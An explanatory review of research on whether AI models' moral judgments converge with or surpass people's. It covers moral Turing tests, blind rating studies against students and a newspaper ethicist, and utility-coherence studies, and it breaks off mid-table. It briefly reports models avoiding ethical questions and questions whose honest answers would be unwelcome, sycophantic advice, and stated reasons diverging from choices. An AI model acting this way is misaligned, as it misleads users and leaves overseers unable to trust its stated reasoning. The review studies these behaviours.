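# Evidence on Whether AI Moral Judgments Converge or Surpass Humans'

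## What would show that an AI's moral judgments match or surpass ours

Research on AI moral judgment compares the answers that AI systems and people give to moral questions, such as whether to report a cheating colleague or when a doctor may withhold treatment. Most of the systems are language models, such as GPT-4o, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text. A model's "judgment" here means the verdict it produces, with or without reasons. The comparison matters in practice because people already ask models for moral advice and companies let models act on their behalf.

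Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next word in text from books and the web, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The text includes advice columns, sermons, court opinions, philosophy papers and many arguments about who was in the wrong, so a model that predicts it well has learned a good deal about which verdicts people give and how they defend them. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Some developers also write principles and have a model criticise, revise or grade answers against them. Human approval is therefore one of the aims of training, which matters when interpreting later experiments that find people approve of a model's answers.

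### Four claims

"AI is now as moral as we are" could mean any of these:

- People prefer a model's moral answers to human ones.
- The model's judgments are consistent.
- Its judgments agree with those of other models, or of people.
- Its judgments are true.

A rating experiment can test whether people prefer a model's moral answers to human ones. Researchers hide who wrote each answer and ask raters which is better. The result measures perceived moral quality, or how good raters think an answer is, rather than whether it is correct. Polished writing and a kind tone could raise perceived quality without improving the verdict.

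To test consistency, researchers reword the same dilemma, or ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and look for cycles. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no single ranking of the three. Preferences are coherent when they cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested language models for this coherence in 2025. Coherence alone doesn't show good moral judgment, since a thoroughly cruel agent could also have coherent preferences.

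Agreement is easy to measure. Researchers give several models and a sample of people the same questions and count how often the answers agree, usually with the average human answers as the baseline. This method can show that a model matches people, but it can't easily show that a model surpasses them, because the scoring treats every departure from the baseline as a mistake, even when the model is right and the people surveyed are wrong.

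Testing directly whether moral judgments are true would require an agreed answer key. Contested questions don't have one, though researchers often write as if they did. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025, many of which used several measures. Of these, 52 compared the model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd-workers or experts, and 28 checked consistency. They object to calling such a standard "ground truth" because reasonable people disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and different ways of pooling their answers give different results. The pooled answers can also be incoherent. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

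Snoswell and colleagues instead want evidence that a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Existing studies fall well short. None of the 69 studies tested whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict. Nearly all used scenarios that already pointed out the morally relevant facts, which the survey compares to doing 99% of the work for the model.

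### The moral Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes for intelligent if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser applied the idea to ethics in 2000, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. To avoid disagreements about ethical standards, they restricted the conversation to morality and left the standard to the judges. If the judges cannot identify the machine more often than chance, it counts as a moral agent on this criterion. A forum thread, *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest*, reproduces the paper's central passage.

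Because what a machine says about morality may not match how it acts, they also described a version of the test based on conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge can identify it more often than chance. But suppose the machine always returns a lost wallet and the human does so only half the time. A judge who notices this pattern can identify the machine, so it will fail because it behaves better than the human.

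Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test, in which the judge says whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if the judge does not rate its conduct as the less moral, so a tie is enough. Recent experiments, notably those of Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in 2024 and Danica Dillion and colleagues in 2025, apply the comparison to written moral answers.

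Both versions of the test are limited by their judges. Commenters in the *Sponsor a “morality turing test” contest* thread pointed out that a psychopath could talk well enough about morality to pass, and that a machine could fail merely by saying something controversial or mentioning a bad consequence that people prefer to ignore. Bohn (2024) still argues in *The Moral Turing Test* that it is a good sufficient test of whether an AI acts morally. On this view, passing would show that an AI acts morally, but failing would not show that it doesn't. Even then, an AI could pass without knowing better than the judges.

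### What "true" could mean

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) uses the term more widely, for any view on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them succeed. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) describes realism's three main rivals. Non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments aim at truth. For A. J. Ayer, calling theft wrong is like saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but are never true, which is how an atheist sees claims about God's wishes. Non-objectivists, among whom the entry places constructivists, accept moral facts but hold that minds make them, for instance through what ideally rational or impartial people would endorse. Which of these views is right affects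 what an AI could be better at. A constructivist could allow that a model works out the implications of our commitments more accurately than we do. An error theorist would find humans and machines equally mistaken.

### Agreement as evidence

Suppose that several judges consider a question separately and come back with the same answer. It is natural to take this as a sign that they are right. The reasoning, for a question with two possible answers, goes like this:

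1. The question has a correct answer, which does not depend on how the judges vote.
2. Each judge is more likely to be right than wrong.
3. The judges' errors are independent, so that learning that one has erred gives no reason to expect an error from another.
4. Therefore the majority's answer is more likely to be right than any single judge's, and adding judges makes it likelier still.

This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Take three independent judges, each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of cases, and exactly two in 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, the figure is about 92%. Unanimity is stronger evidence than a bare majority. All three judges are wrong in only 2.7% of cases, so when they all agree they are right about 93% of the time (34.3 out of 37.0).

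If the three judges were instead copies of one judge, they would always agree and be right 70% of the time, so hearing from all three would tell us no more than hearing from one.

Real judges usually fall somewhere in between. For example, three judges might each be right 85% of the time, independently, in the four cases out of five where nothing misleads them. In the fifth case they share a bias, and each is right only 10% of the time. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall, and their majority is right about 76% of the time. Adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. In the biased cases, adding judges lowers accuracy, from 10% for a single judge to less than 3% for a majority of three. All three agree on the wrong answer in 73% of those cases, and an observer who sees only their answers can't distinguish this from agreement on the right one.

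Judges who never influence one another can still err together because they share evidence, concepts or methods, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. The same entry describes a dilemma that the worked example illustrates. Across all cases, the judges are competent but their errors are linked. If the cases are sorted by whether the bias is at work, the errors within each group become independent, but the judges are no longer competent on the biased cases.

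Slavery is an example from moral history. Its injustice now seems obvious, but Sarah McGrath writes in *Moral Knowledge* that the claim that slavery is unjust "would have seemed obviously false to countless human beings" who understood it perfectly well (quoted in Phillips 2020, which has the same title). Some philosophers suspect that all human moral agreement has a common source of this kind. Sharon Street argues that evolution shaped moral beliefs in ways that had nothing to do with their truth, so any match between those beliefs and the truth would be a coincidence. David Enoch replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the match would not be a coincidence if cooperation and social bonds, which evolution favoured, really are valuable.

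### Recognising a better judge

A judge who surpasses us must sometimes disagree with us, and then our agreement is no help in showing that the judge is right. McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, set out the difficulty in 2008 as part of a larger argument that our controversial moral beliefs do not amount to knowledge. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement*, reconstructs it, and the part about expertise comes to this:

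1. To recognise someone as an expert, we need an independent check that they are more reliable than most people, and the check must not itself be seriously controversial.
2. On contested moral questions we have no such check, because there is no agreed set of moral facts to score people against.
3. Therefore we cannot tell who the experts on those questions are, even if some exist.

Anyone can check a weather forecast by stepping outside to see whether it is raining. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert, in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that customers can likewise judge cobblers by whose shoes last, whatever the cobblers' theories of shoemaking. But to rank the utilitarian Peter Singer against the Kantian Christine Korsgaard, we have to use our own moral judgment, which is itself in doubt. Pierson noted that people with poor moral judgment will therefore tend to pick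 advisers who share their errors, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find a good guide.

Jason Decker and Daniel Groll think that demanding an uncontroversial check would rule out things we know. Some pastors believe that the earth is under 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils as misleading evidence. They reject the check that identifies biologists as the experts, yet we surely know that the earth is old. Cosker-Rowland answers that we may still prefer the biologists' theory because, other things being equal, a theory that adds fewer new kinds of entity is better, and the pastors do not appear to reject that principle. Few moral disputes can be settled by a shared principle of this kind.

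A more promising reply is to look for errors instead of experts. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money was distorting their opponents' moral views, because financial interest distorts judgment on other subjects, where we can check. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, notes that McGrath accepted this point, and he argues that it can also count against one side of a current controversy. If he is right, the way a judge reached a verdict can be evidence of how reliable the verdict is, even when nobody can check the verdict itself.

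McGrath has a partial answer. If you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come to accept your view on further reflection, I have some reason to trust you where we still disagree. She told Pierson and Gibert that ethics and weather forecasting differ only in degree. But my changes of mind must have been improvements for this reasoning to work, and an adviser who was merely persuasive would build up the same record.

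Deferring to others on moral matters at all also seems odd. A man who gives up meat only because his wife says that eating it is wrong seems stranger than one who turns left only because she says so. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath used this oddness to challenge realists, arguing that if there are deep moral facts, some people should be better at finding them, and deferring to those people should be unremarkable. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers realists a reply, which is that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deference to an equal, and that would be suspicious in any field.

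### Whether better reasoners would converge

McGrath said in the same interview that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. Michael Smith and Derek Parfit both gave reasons to expect agreement under ideal conditions. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith analysed what we have reason to do as what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and held that fully rational people would converge on the same wants. On his account, there would be no moral facts without that convergence. Parfit's claim in *On What Matters* (2011) is about beliefs. He thought people would hold similar moral views if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same concepts, had thought through the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

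Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds instead that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

How far this conflicts with Smith and Parfit depends on the link between moral belief and motivation. If someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it, then the paperclip machine could hold every moral belief that Parfit's ideal thinkers would reach and still make paperclips. Smith would call such a machine irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because intelligence in his sense does not require everything that Smith requires for full rationality.

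Observed agreement would support Smith or Parfit if thinkers with different starting points drew closer because they reasoned better or learned more, and if nothing else they had in common explained the change. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if all the AI systems that developers happen to build agreed on everything.

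## Is AI moral reasoning better than people's?

Several research teams have asked people to rate or choose between moral answers written by humans and by language models, without saying who wrote which. Raters usually judge the models' answers to be as good as the humans' or slightly better. How much this tells us about the models' reasoning depends on who wrote the human answers and why the raters chose as they did.

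### GPT-4 against undergraduates

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran what they believed was the first systematic trial of the comparative moral Turing test. A machine passes this test if judges rate its answers as equal to or better than people's. The researchers used ten short descriptions of bad behaviour. Five involved moral wrongs, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Sixty-eight undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course explained in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and two raters picked the best answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer each time. Selecting the best human answers gave the human side an advantage, although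 the students were beginners in philosophy.

Both answers about the robbery condemn the robber. The student complains that the robber "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4's answer cites the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and adds that the money would prolong a cycle of addiction. Since the verdict is the same, a rater who prefers one answer is choosing between explanations.

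The paper's abstract gives the number of people who completed the survey, 299, but the analysis covers 286 US adults because 13 people failed a check question. For each of the ten pairs of responses, participants answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which responder was more virtuous. They could also answer "no preference". Choosing GPT-4 counted as −1, choosing the student as +1 and no preference as 0. Adding these up across the ten pairs gives a score for each question between −10 and +10.

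The median score for agreement was −2, which a participant could get by choosing GPT-4 six times and the student four times, or by choosing GPT-4 twice and having no preference about the other eight pairs. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality, and −1 for virtue, fairness, trustworthiness and being a better person. There was no significant difference for compassion, emotion or bias. Averaged over all ten questions, the median was −1.40, which is equivalent to choosing GPT-4 about 5.7 times out of ten for someone who always expressed a preference.

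A large majority of participants slightly preferred GPT-4. Aharoni and colleagues call this effect large (r = −0.64), which can mislead because r grows when most people prefer the same side, even if each prefers it only slightly. They calculated r by dividing the test's z-score by the square root of the number of participants (−10.88/√286).

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to pick it out. Of the participants, 80.1% were right more than half the time. That required only six correct answers out of ten, which about 38% of people would get by guessing. Average accuracy was lower, at about 71%, ranging from 58% on a case of fire-setting to 82% on one about trying on a shirt in a shop. Because participants could tell its answers apart, GPT-4 failed the original moral Turing test, though it had passed the comparative one. The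 authors suggest that participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better. Participants more often cited word choice and length, each mentioned by about 70% of them. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. Only seven people had suspected a chatbot before the researchers mentioned one.

### GPT-4o against a newspaper ethicist

Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray set a harder test than comparison with first-year students in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). They first compared moral explanations by a GPT model with those of a representative sample of Americans. The model was GPT-3.5-turbo and 501 US adults rated the explanations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The raters found the model's explanations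 slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful.

In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than Appiah's. The Decoder reports no significant difference in nuance, but Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* lists nuance among the model's advantages.

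GPT-4o may have been trained on some of those columns, including Appiah's replies. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, noted this risk and avoided it by using 20 dilemmas that the column printed after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the influence of style on raters' choices. The three researchers work at the Wharton business school, and their 187 participants were 69 of its MBA students, 100 laypeople from an online panel, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics.

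Some participants saw one piece of advice at a time and rated its usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Others saw both pieces side by side and chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Laypeople chose it in 59.6% of cases, the experts in 55.5% and the MBA students in 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts were assigned to make these choices, so the true rate at which ethicists choose GPT-4's advice could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters, too wide a range to show whether they prefer it.

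Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 new lay participants at random into three groups:

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whom they would rather ask | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with labels | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without labels | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% could reflect people warming to AI advice once they had read it, but the question also changed, as the authors acknowledge. Someone may find a chatbot's advice more useful and still prefer to ask a person. The second and third groups differed only in the labels, so the labels lowered the share choosing GPT-4 by about seven percentage points. On four dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after seeing the advice. These were mostly less emotional questions, such as whether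 to move unattended beach gear, and Appiah had told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was abstract.

People also seem to favour what they take to be human. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two models in OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 family. Another 153 people guessed whether each answer came from a human or a machine, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and justification. They showed no overall preference for either source. They agreed more with the humans when a choice had no moral stakes, and showed no clear preference on dilemmas such as whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. They agreed more with the models on dilemmas that required harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

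That last preference was significant only for the newer of the two models. That model was less likely than the human respondents to approve of the sacrifice in such cases, and participants tended to respond less favorably to justifications with words like "lives" and "save". Because the measure of agreement combined verdict and justification, participants may have liked the model's conclusions more than its reasoning.

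Participants agreed with an answer more when they believed a human had written it, regardless of who actually had. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI, but participants may instead have guessed that a machine wrote the answers they disliked. The Wharton experiment rules out that explanation because its labels were truthful and the researchers randomly assigned who saw them. Support for the AI still fell when people knew the source.

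### What raters reward

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues in the same journal, attributes the models' higher ratings to their writing style. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. GPT-4's answers were longer than the students', and Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. That language could explain some, but not all, of GPT-4o's higher ratings.

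Garcia and colleagues tested style more directly by having GPT-3.5 rewrite one model's answers to look human, with fewer words and some typos. Participants then showed no preference for the AI on footbridge-type dilemmas. This is weak evidence that style explains the preference for AI answers, because participants had not significantly preferred that model's original answers either.

The Wharton result suggests that style is not the whole explanation either, since GPT-4 at least matched Appiah while imitating him. But a model that copies a good columnist's style may also copy what makes him persuasive, and style is hard to separate from reasoning in moral argument. Someone who explains clearly why an act wrongs its victim has both written and reasoned well. Christian Terwiesch, who co-wrote the Wharton study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice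 Columnist* that a persuasive adviser can also persuade you that the advice is good.

In the same article, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to letting crowd workers decide the matter. A rater who reads quickly may wrongly reject an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. This is a practical case of McGrath's problem of recognising moral experts. The Wharton experts partly answer the objection, since they did not favour Appiah's answers either, but there were very few of them.

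Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, gives a more specific reason to distrust ratings. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that people trusted and preferred sycophantic AI even though it distorted their judgment. If I ask whether I was right to stop speaking to my brother, I am likely to rate an adviser who says yes highly. Aharoni's raters were less exposed to this bias because they read about strangers' misdeeds and had no personal stake. The finding matters more for people who ask chatbots about their own quarrels and for developers who train models on users' approval.

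Even an excellent explanation may have little to do with what the model would choose. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this with the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had other models assign each answer to a stage. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. In most models, the reasons and choices broadly matched. In some, mainly mid-sized ones such as Llama 4 Scout, the reasons appealed to high principles but the choices fit a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They suspect a wider "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the language of mature moral reasoning in post-training without learning to reason that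 way.

The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people by the reasons they gave, and it isn't obvious how a bare choice, such as stealing a drug to save a dying spouse, could belong to a stage. The paper acknowledges that the top stages resemble what developers train models to say, and the AI judges had similar training. Still, if there is a gap between reasons and choices, raters who see only explanations could not notice it.

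### Testing moral skills separately

If raters only say which answer they prefer overall, their ratings could hide particular weaknesses. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits moral competence into five skills: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall judgment, and noticing what further information is needed. Raters answered a separate question about each skill, but they were lay people, so the test still has the problem of relying on lay preferences.

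The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. Six models competed with non-philosophers, whose best answer to each vignette the researchers had selected, and 590 raters compared answers in pairs. To combine these comparisons, the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor *i* a score β*ᵢ* such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*)).

GPT-4o scored 0.33 at picking out relevant features, on a scale where the human score was fixed at 0, so its answer would beat the human answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any skill. The models' lead was smallest at connecting reasons to features, where only GPT-4o was significantly ahead.

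Vignettes of this kind make the relevant facts obvious by leaving out irrelevant ones and using loaded verbs like "steal" or "lie", as do most scenarios in the studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 scenarios from an unpublished collection, removed the loaded language and mixed in irrelevant facts. They also added answers by professional moral philosophers, again choosing the best for each case.

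Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the non-philosophers at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score of −0.35, which means it would win about 41% of comparisons with them. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as the non-philosophers. No model differed significantly from them at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

The paper concludes that standard tests overstate models' ability by removing the need to discern what is relevant. That may well be right, but the new scenarios were both noisier and unfamiliar, and the experiment can't show which change lowered the models' performance. A model whose training data included the published vignettes would lose that advantage on new ones, however clearly they were written. The raters also differed, since most of the first group were North American and most of the second lived in the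 United Kingdom.

The philosophers did no better than the non-philosophers on any of the five skills. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday dilemmas, or it may help in ways the lay raters couldn't see. If the raters missed such differences, they might also miss a model's strengths and faults.

### Newer models

In the two blind comparisons published in 2026, the Wharton team tested GPT-4, and Garcia and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, both of which are older than GPT-4o. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o with far more capable models, so results from all these models are a poor guide to how the best current ones would do against Appiah. Higher ratings for current models would also be hard to interpret, because a model that reasons better probably also writes more persuasively.

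Some recent tests don't use human raters. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes 1,000 cases in which the researchers changed details that should make no moral difference and checked whether eight models still named the same moral features. The models often listed more or fewer features after a change, but the content stayed much the same. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a model that overlooked the same important consideration every time would also pass. The paper acknowledges that such a test is better at identifying unreliable models than at confirming good ones.

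Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reanalysed MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should contain. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, essays by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 68% to 72% of the weighted checklist. Zhu and Lazar thought it unfair to judge essays against checklists, since nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. When they asked the models to write checklists instead, as the philosophers had, the models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

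The models also raised points that the philosophers had left out. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model made and 2,542 that only a philosopher made. Many of the models' extra points concerned how to think about a case, for instance by separating facts from assumptions. On consequences and harm, the counts were nearly even, at 878 for the models and 917 for the philosophers.

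The results for small models make these figures less impressive. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models can identify which considerations matter. But the result may also mean that listing considerations is too easy a task to distinguish good moral reasoners from mediocre ones. Models did differ in the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, where they had to find the relevant facts among distractions.

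Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. The benchmark requires criteria to be general, so they had GPT-5.4 rewrite those that weren't and Gemini 3.1 Pro check the changes. The two models altered 44% of the criteria, and the average essay score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria do seem to have demanded particular wording or combined several requirements. But more general criteria are easier to satisfy, and the philosophers did not review the new ones.

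Only models did the essay task. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without a human score for comparison, even a model that meets only 60% of the philosophers' criteria could be doing worse than people, equally well, or better.

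## Do AI models hold consistent values?

People who rate moral advice usually see one answer to each question. Their ratings can't show whether the model would reach the same verdict if someone reworded the question, or whether its verdicts on different questions are consistent with each other.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, a team led from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, studied whether a model's choices between outcomes are coherent enough to be described by a utility function. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, it has no utility function, because no set of numbers fits those preferences. Having a utility function does not make an agent a utilitarian, since the numbers only represent what it prefers, whatever its reasons.

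### From choices to a utility function

The procedure, which the researchers applied to 23 models, goes like this:

1. Assemble 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and let it answer only with a letter.
3. Ask 20 times, ten times in each order, and record how often the model chooses each outcome.
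4. Repeat this for about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating on pairs that the earlier answers leave in doubt.
5. Fit a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single fixed number.

Swapping the order of the two outcomes keeps a habit of answering "A" from being mistaken for a preference. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome ten times out of 20, so it would count as indifferent.

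The bell curves allow for a model that wavers. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1. Then the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose *x* about 76% of the time. With means of 3 and 0, it should choose *x* about 98% of the time. A program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones as closely as possible. The researchers then check whether the fitted numbers also predict the model's choices on pairs that they left out of the fitting.

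### How coherent the choices were

The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on those new pairs, compared with 50.3% when the researchers ran the same procedure on random answers. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples of outcomes, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them in a quarter. Across the models, the accuracy of the fit rose with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 75.6%.

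Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility values a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Stronger models came closer to this rule, with a correlation of −87.4% between MMLU scores and the size of the error.

Preferences that are coherent at any one moment can still conflict over time. In the experiments on delayed rewards, stronger models' choices between $1,000 now and a larger sum later fitted a hyperbolic curve more closely than weaker models' did. Human choices also tend to fit this curve. People who discount the future this way can prefer $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, then take the $1,000 when the year is up.

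The paper concludes that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their choices do have a structure that random answers lack, but a model could produce it without caring about any of the outcomes. Many of the 500 outcomes are easy to compare, such as a new kayak and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and a model could rank them well using what it learned from its training text about what people generally welcome or dread. Weak models may also look incoherent because they misread the question. The paper also reports that a simple statistical model based on a large Llama model's internal activity predicted its utilities nearly as well as its choices did, while the same method barely beat chance on a small model. This shows that the ranking exists inside the large network, but knowledge of what people value would presumably be detectable there too.

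### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely quoted result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get such figures, the researchers elicited utilities for different numbers of the same good, such as lives in a given country, and fitted a curve to each:

U(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*.

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. In an invented example, *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, because ln(1) is 0. It takes e^2.3, or about 10, American lives to reach the same utility. If the American curve rose half as steeply, with *a* at 0.5, the rate would be about 100. A model whose utilities rise slowly with the number of lives can therefore have an extreme exchange rate even when its preference between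 countries is modest.

Olli Järviniemi, an AI safety researcher, has objected to reading these exchange rates as decisions the model would make. The wording of the prompt supports him. It describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", and the model has to say which implied state it would prefer, not how it would run a rescue or spend a budget. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities when asked directly, and the exchange rate doesn't show whether the model would follow that denial or the implied ranking if it had medicine to distribute. They also acknowledge that the prompts set no common starting point. For instance, a model that assumes cancer has already been cured may place little value on news of a cure.

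The setting may also matter. The researchers found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typos or placed the questions after long software logs. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that changing a model's deployment context shifts its preferences between countries, the same preferences that the exchange rates depend on. The ten-to-one figure is best read as a sign of a bias that developers should investigate, rather than as a prediction of the trades GPT-4o would make.

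### Rewriting a model's values

If a model has a utility function, developers might be able to change it. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with a simulated citizen assembly. They had a language model play citizens based on profiles of real people from US census data, and recorded which outcomes the assembly preferred. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to give the same answers. Training raised the share of test questions on which its choices matched the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political preferences also moved away from the tight cluster where most models fall.

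No actual citizens took part, so the target was a language model's estimate of what Americans want. The paper presents the work as a proof of concept. Still, it shows that a fairly simple form of training can replace much of a small model's ranking, and the method would work the same way whether the assembly's preferences were wise or foolish.

### Acting on preferences

All of these are stated preferences, meaning what a model says it prefers. Revealed preferences are what it chooses when it must act on the choice, and in people the two often differ. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured revealed preferences by having 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. A model might choose between sorting 80 words and sorting 160, between two questions from the website Quora, or between two professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark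 based on real occupations.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a general capability index) and stronger preferences. This supports Mazeika and colleagues with newer models and a more demanding test. However, some weaker models mostly chose whichever option was in a particular position, which also produces cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation weakened only slightly on Quora, to −0.60, but on the GDPval tasks it was −0.25, which could easily be chance. They prefer the unfiltered results because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair description of behaviour, but a model that keeps picking the second option shows no preference that the test can detect, rather than conflicting values.

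These preferences were about work, and few were moral. Models chose shorter versions of tedious tasks and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. All 20 models also avoided requests for ethical judgments.

Choosing a task is different from caring about the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first used Mazeika's method to elicit rankings from seven models. The rankings covered saving the lives of people of different religions and countries, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They were as consistent as before, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 in predicting choices that were not used to fit them.

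The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the models that if the entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. This outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

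| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
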